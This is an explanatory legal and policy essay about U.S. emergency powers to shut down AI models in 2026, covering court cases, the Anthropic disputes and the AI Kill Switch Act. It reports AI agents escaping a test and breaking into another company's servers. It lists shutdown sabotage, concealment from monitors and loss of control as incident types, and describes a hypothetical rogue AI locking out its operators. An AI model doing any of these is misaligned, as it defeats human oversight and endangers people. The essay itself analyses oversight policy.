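### When can officials act first and hold a hearing later?

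The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away its property or legal rights. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal officials immediately close a strip mine that endangered public health or safety, with a hearing for the owner afterward.

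A model that was breaking into hospital computer systems would be at least as urgent a danger as an unsafe mine, so a judge would probably accept a shutdown without a prior hearing. But the mining law in *Hodel* gave officials the power to close mines, described the dangers that justified it, and entitled owners to a decision on temporary relief within five days. No federal law does this for AI, and *Hodel* lets officials postpone a hearing only when they already have the power to act.

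When the danger develops more slowly, companies have stronger rights. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned a Chinese-owned American company that had bought wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it before the order. In August 2026 the same court applied a similar rule to Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company", because the government had not shown a particular need to hurry.

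Lin relied on both cases. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so she saw nothing urgent about a possible flaw in a future version. The Pentagon had also given itself up to six months to remove the current version. At the appeals court, government lawyer Sharon Swingle argued that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

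The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument. It added that any failure to give notice under the 2018 law did no harm, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and refused on June 3 to change its mind. This reasoning considerably weakens the right to notice, because an official who has publicly committed to a decision is unlikely to reverse it after reading the company's response. Hegseth had ended his February announcement with "This decision is final".

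Commerce gave Anthropic no hearing before the Fable 5 order took effect. *Ralls* suggests that Anthropic could have demanded the unclassified reasons for the order soon afterward, even if a judge had accepted that the matter was urgent.

### Is switching off a model a restraint on speech?

Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterward. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

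The government met the standard for blocking publication once, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. A judge might reason the same way about a model that could help someone design a deadly virus. But as in the *Progressive* case, an order would become pointless once the developer had published the model's weights.

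These cases involved written articles, and it is unclear how far a running model counts as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export rules on encryption software, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Another court had gone further in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) and found such rules an unlawful prior restraint, but it withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never produced a ruling. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to the government. The court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting online a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

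Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because people cannot read them. A chatbot's answers look much more like speech, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a case. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic curation as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), although several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

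A judge who did treat a chatbot's answers as speech would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the test for rules aimed at something other than a message. The order would have to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a test of this kind applied and unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. But Congress had passed that law specifically for TikTok and given the company 270 days to comply.

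Under this test, an order withdrawing a whole model is most vulnerable because of its breadth. Almost everything people asked Fable 5 to do was unrelated to hacking, and Anthropic's new classifier later blocked the disputed technique without withdrawing the model. If a similar fix were available on the first day, officials would struggle to justify a complete ban. The speech argument would be very weak in the loss-of-control case, because officials would be trying to stop a break-in and the public might never have used the model.

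### Did Congress clearly authorize the order?

A company can also argue that officials have read too much into an old statute. This argument rests on the major questions doctrine, the demand for clear congressional authorization that divided the justices over tariffs. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a rarely invoked part of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

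The Court has applied the same reasoning in emergencies. In August 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it ended a federal ban on evictions that rested on a 1944 law mentioning fumigation and pest extermination. In January 2022 it blocked a rule requiring about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take regular tests, although Congress had expressly authorized the workplace safety agency to issue emergency standards.

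Most ways of shutting down an American model would also use an old law in a new way. A narrow order could still survive, because telling one company to stop one research model would probably not count as a major question, though withdrawing a leading model from the whole market might. Rozenshtein points out that the Defense Production Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly authorized some compulsion.

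The government could reply that the doctrine has an exception for foreign affairs, as the tariff dissenters argued. But a developer might not need the doctrine. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A developer could argue that the ordinary meaning of a law about coal plants or factory orders does not include switching off software.

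### What weakens judicial review?

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, largely because it deferred to officials' judgment of the danger. Lin quoted that decision's warning that national security does not justify "abdication of the judicial role". The D.C. Circuit was more deferential when it refused on April 8 to pause the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

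Deference would help the government most in the foreign attack case, where officials may have intelligence that nobody else has. It makes less sense when the dispute is about how a model works, because the developer may understand the model better than officials do. The Pentagon's abandoned claim that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely is an example.

A judge can read classified evidence without showing it to the company, and *Ralls* gives the company no right to see it. The Pentagon filed its whole record publicly, so Anthropic could correct the technical claims in it. If Commerce had shown a judge its unpublished evaluation of Fable 5 in private, Anthropic could not have answered it point by point.

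**The export exemption.** Many of Lin's findings rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to a statute. Congress exempted export control decisions from nearly all of that law. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but if it argues only that Commerce misread its powers, it faces a much harder test. The company must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass". Legion LegalTech's argument from the Berman Amendment was promising because the amendment is a specific prohibition.

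**Narrow injunctions.** In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people who have not sued. If Legion had won its case over Fable 5, the judge might have restored access for Legion alone, while a win for Anthropic would have restored it for all Anthropic's customers. Judges can still cancel a decision for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the export exemption rules that out too. The developer is therefore the best plaintiff.

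### How fast did the courts move?

The table counts days from the government's action, or from the day Anthropic received notice of the exclusion.

| Government action | First ruling | Latest ruling on its legality |
|---|---|---|
| Steel mill seizure, April 8, 1952 | 1 day: judge refuses to pause it | 55 days: Supreme Court strikes it down |
| Vaccine-or-test rule, November 5, 2021 | 1 day: appeals court pauses it | 69 days: Supreme Court blocks it |
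| Trump and Hegseth's orders against Anthropic, February 27, 2026 | 27 days: Lin pauses them | 181 days: Lin rules against them |
| Exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law, March 4, 2026 | 35 days: D.C. Circuit refuses to pause it | 205 days: D.C. Circuit upholds it |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12, 2026 | None in 18 days | None |

By this measure, neither court in the Pentagon dispute would have ruled before the June export order ended. But Anthropic caused some of the delay in California by waiting ten days to sue. Lin paused the orders 17 days after it did. If Anthropic had sued on the night of the export order and a judge had also taken 17 days, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before Commerce withdrew the controls. A company can also ask for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes grant within days.

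The Pentagon Papers case was even faster. The government went to court on June 15, 1971, and the Supreme Court ruled on June 30. The Nixon administration needed a judge's order to stop the newspapers, and the judges knew that each day of delay kept a story out of print. In June 2026, the Commerce Department could act without anyone's permission. Fable 5 went offline before any court ruling, so delay in court would have favored the government.

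### Do the courts come too late?

A developer that wins in court after a month cannot get back the customers it lost in the meantime. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns before Judge Lin paused the measures. The threat of an order may also be enough to change a company's behavior, as Rozenshtein observed before the February deadline. Anthropic held out, but other AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

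The possibility of having to answer for an unlawful order later does little to make federal officials careful. The president has complete immunity from damages for official acts. In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), the Supreme Court refused to let men detained after the September 11 attacks sue senior officials for damages over the policies behind their detention. The government itself can be liable for some wrongs by its employees, but not usually for their policy judgments.

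State officials face more personal risk than federal officials, because a federal law, Section 1983, lets people sue them for violating constitutional rights. But they are protected unless the right was clearly established at the time, and hardly any rights concerning AI shutdowns are. The first state official to order an unlawful shutdown would therefore probably owe no damages.

Late rulings are more useful as guidance for the next emergency, and the government cannot always avoid one by withdrawing its order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials took a man off the No Fly List after he sued, then argued that this ended the case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. Anthropic could have made a similar argument after June 30, since Commerce had kept open the possibility of new controls.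 But by then its models were back on sale, and it would soon need the department's cooperation to release the next one.

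## Should Congress create an emergency power specifically for AI?

Congress probably should create an emergency power for AI, so that officials no longer have to stretch other laws as they did with export controls in June 2026. But the best-known proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government act only after an incident. It might not have covered OpenAI's escaped agents in July, and it would not have covered Anthropic's Fable 5.

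### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The copy on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, so its drafters wrote that version before the public knew about the intrusion. That may explain why it fits the incident so awkwardly.

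The bill would make large AI companies build the means to shut down their systems. It would also let the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, order them to use it. An AI system falls under the bill if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company falls under it by meeting all of these conditions:

- it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one
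- it offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year

The secretary would have to update these definitions by regulation within 90 days and then every year, so the law's reach could change a lot without another vote in Congress.

Each company would need to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off one account or every user, and shut the model down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

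- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

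The loss-of-control category is very broad because it requires no harm. The bill's examples are serious, such as a model that subverts its monitoring or gets access to its own weights. But an AI office assistant that deleted a customer's files while trying to tidy a folder would arguably qualify too. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

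Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that a covered incident "has occurred" and consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could block the order. The company would have to comply, warn its users as far as practicable, and preserve the model's weights and activity records. CISA would check that it had obeyed.

A company could petition the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. In the Pentagon dispute, that court took 35 days just to deny Anthropic's request for a pause. The bill also sets no limit on how long an order can last, whereas an emergency order to protect the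 power grid expires after 15 days.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The higher fine would be about 15% of average daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The secretary could impose it only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so on the first night of an emergency the government would rely more on a clause that lets the attorney general sue for "appropriate relief", such as an injunction.

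The bill treats a violation caused by a technical defect as if it had not happened, provided the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose off switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a fine by repairing the switch a few weeks later.

### Would the bill have helped in 2026?

The bill's sponsors say in a press release that it addresses the problems behind both the July escape and the June export order (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but the bill's text only partly supports that claim.

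The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test in July. An op-ed against the bill, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, concludes that the exclusion covers exactly the kind of event that first worried Congress.

The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and that agents breaking into another company's servers are no longer in an environment their developer controls. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's test was still running during the break-in. Officials should not have to win that argument before they can act in an emergency.

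The research model was also unreleased, but this would probably not have protected OpenAI, because the company sells other models and the bill covers any qualifying technology "of such covered entity". An order could therefore have reached the research model if the computing power behind it cost more than $100 million. The bill would not cover a start-up that had spent billions on its first model and sold nothing, however dangerous the model was.

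The revenue test could create another gap. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If a judge applied the $500 million threshold to each model separately, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January. It makes more sense to add up a company's revenue from all its covered models, but a company fighting an order would argue for counting each model separately.

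Even if the bill had applied, it would have saved only a few days. Its 15-day reporting deadline, the same as California's, would have come too late to help. But the secretary could have acted on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, and an immediate order might have stopped the research model four days before OpenAI did.

In the Fable 5 case, officials worried about what hackers might do with the model, which was behaving much as its users asked. A jailbreak is not concealment by the model, and nobody had reported deaths or large losses, so the secretary could not have ordered anything. In most versions of the dangerous model case, the secretary also could not act until someone had used the model to do great harm.

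Some supporters describe the bill as stronger than it is. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in the sponsors' press release that it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the bill, that phrase appears in a passage about rules CISA should consider writing for companies. CISA might require a developer to slow down a model when there are signs of danger, but the secretary could not order a shutdown on those signs alone.

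The bill also tells the secretary to consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, but no definition could recall published copies.

### Is a kill switch itself dangerous?

The *CyberScoop* op-ed compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and data but gave the government access to them. In 1994, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit that access. The op-ed argues that a mandatory kill switch would also be a deliberate weakness, which attackers would look for and eventually find.

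The op-ed concedes that the comparison is limited, because the Clipper Chip exposed people's messages while a kill switch makes a service unavailable. More importantly, under the bill the company would hold the switch and use it when ordered, and the government would not get a key. Companies that run models on their own computers can already do this, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours in June. A formal requirement might even make existing controls safer if CISA's rules made companies protect and test them.

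The objection is much stronger against some other designs. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without valid authorization, according to Axios. Anyone who stole or blocked the authorizations could disable many computers at once. By contrast, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can cut off a single AI agent's credentials. A stolen copy of that control would do less damage if the operator limited it to one agent.

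Opponents also warn that a shutdown could harm the systems people depend on. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed by a group of lawyers and technologists, calls instead for rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. It describes a hypothetical rogue AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. This scenario is a good argument for keeping the switch outside the system it controls and having a way to cut the power if every login fails, but a weaker argument against having a switch. Better testing makes such an emergency less likely but does not help people once one has begun.

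The sponsors address the concern about infrastructure with a graduated response. CISA would have to consider rules under which companies slow a model down, disable one of its abilities, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version before shutting the model off. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing those rules. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares such controls to brakes, which let a car go fast.

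The duty to consider infrastructure applies to the rules, but emergency orders need only be proportionate to the incident. If a hospital used a model to monitor patients, the secretary could in principle switch it off without first considering what would happen to the patients. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to weigh the harm of a shutdown before each order, except when a delay of minutes would matter.

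### How do the other bills compare?

Moran has also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to an op-ed that Ted Lieu's office republished, it would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. For the most serious incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress. If the seven days ran from the day OpenAI made the connection, the company would have had to report by July 27.

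Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a broader framework on July 21. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), its main AI safety bill, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. Developers that refused could be fined at least $100,000 a day, but the agency could not block a release or require changes. The bill would define covered models by their capabilities, so a powerful model could be covered even if it was cheap to train. The requirement would not apply to a model that was never released.

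The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Because the bill aims to keep companies from building such systems at all, it depends less on officials noticing an emergency in time. Much would depend on whether the list of forbidden traits covered only the systems Congress feared.

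| Bill | When the government could step in | Who decides | How a company could object | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Homeland security secretary | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Introduced in the House on July 23; not law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | After an incident or the discovery of a dangerous capability, but only to receive a report | Commerce Department | No shutdown order to challenge | Introduced in the House; not law |
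| Secure AI Act | Before the release of any covered model, but only to test it | National Security Agency | No process for disputing test results | Introduced in the Senate in July; not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At any time, without an emergency | Congress, through the ban itself | In court, as with other federal laws | In a Senate committee since September; not law |

The most serious rival to the Kill Switch Act is the FRONTIER Act, the bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would also displace some state laws. According to CFO Dive, it would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", so officials would not have to wait for harm. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also cover risks from developing, storing or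 using a model, so the power would extend to unreleased models.

To use the FRONTIER Act's power, officials would need to foresee a material risk of harm on the scale that New York's RAISE Act calls catastrophic, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The July escape involved the kinds of conduct the act covers, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, but showing that damage on that scale was coming would have been much harder. The Kill Switch Act would therefore let officials act on smaller incidents, while the FRONTIER Act would let them act earlier on large ones.

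The FRONTIER Act also defines a frontier model by a minimum amount of computing power used to train it, which Commerce could raise but not lower. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the department could not extend the law to those models.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out another weakness in the bill. Its limits on state laws do not depend on its federal duties surviving, so if a court struck down the reporting rules, states might still be unable to enforce their own. The sponsors have since proposed changes. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an updated version would broaden incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses, which would better suit an event like July's.

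Other proposals are unfinished. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs said it would include "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). The sponsors have not published the bill's text, so it is not yet known what evidence of danger officials would need.

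### Should a judge decide first?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have such a power. In an essay published days before the June export order, he argued that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein observes that Amodei presumably did not have in mind the order Anthropic then received, which came with no published standard and during a feud with the Pentagon.

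Anthropic's proposal became narrower over the following months. Quartz (2026) reported that its June framework listed four dangers that could justify government action: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, kept only the first three. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent and meet the same thresholds of harm as in the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

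Safety advocates reacted angrily. Shakeel Hashim, writing for Transformer, said the draft would make a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI criticized the draft for relying on outside evaluators without licensing them. He expects the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

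Anthropic has an obvious interest in making itself hard to shut down, but it also has good reason to distrust officials who can act alone. Involving a judge would make it harder for an administration to punish a company for its politics. It would also take time, and the draft adds further delay. An evaluator who found an imminent danger could take up to 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce, as Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes, but OpenAI's agents moved much faster than that in July.

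Congress could let the government act quickly and still involve a judge by adapting the seven-day rule for emergency surveillance under FISA. The secretary could order a shutdown immediately, but the order would lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. The government would have to prove its case, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the company has to challenge the order and stay offline while it waits for a ruling.

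Judges and officials would still need reliable evidence of danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and warns that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on testing methods that do not yet exist. The lack of such methods is a bigger problem for a power to prevent harm than for one that officials can use only after an incident, when the damage is visible.

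### Would a new power make emergency rule normal?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause development. They argue that lawmakers have not settled who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), Frazier warns that public fear of AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

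The events of 2026 give Frazier's warning some support, since Commerce forced Fable 5 off the market before anyone had shown that it had caused harm. But the department did so without a law on AI emergencies, which suggests that refusing to write one does not stop officials from acting and may just lead them to use laws with weaker safeguards. Frazier's concern is a better argument for precise triggers than for having no law. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control is loose enough that a future secretary could use it against almost any AI product that misbehaved.

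Legal scholars have had a similar argument about emergency powers in general. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, of Berkeley Law School, contend that governments may sometimes use these powers for lasting reforms, if the measures have broad bipartisan support and do not fall unfairly on vulnerable groups. In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, they stress that they would keep time limits and active court review. By their test, President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 was legitimate, while Trump's border wall and President Biden's student loan forgiveness were not.

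Schmidt and Kimbrell, of the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation, reject the test in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. They argue that fear produces a "mirage of consensus", because people rally behind a leader and opponents keep quiet. They add that the Senate had voted down a rescue of the car industry before Bush acted, and that the Constitution already provides a way to measure consensus, which is to pass a law. Chachko and Linos reply that their time limits and their rule against unfair burdens guard against agreement driven by panic.

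The critics' point favors legislating on AI now. If Congress waits for a disaster, the president may act without a statute but with the support of frightened party leaders, and judges would have to decide whether that support had any legal weight. A law passed in advance would let members debate what should trigger the power before a crisis such as an attack on a hospital. It would also separate a short shutdown from a lasting change in how the government controls AI, which should need its own vote.

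Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so any emergency power for AI that hasn't passed by then will have to wait for the new Congress. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that even then, AI legislation would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. A narrow emergency power may have better prospects than comprehensive AI rules, since it would give the president clear authority to do something his administration has already done without it.
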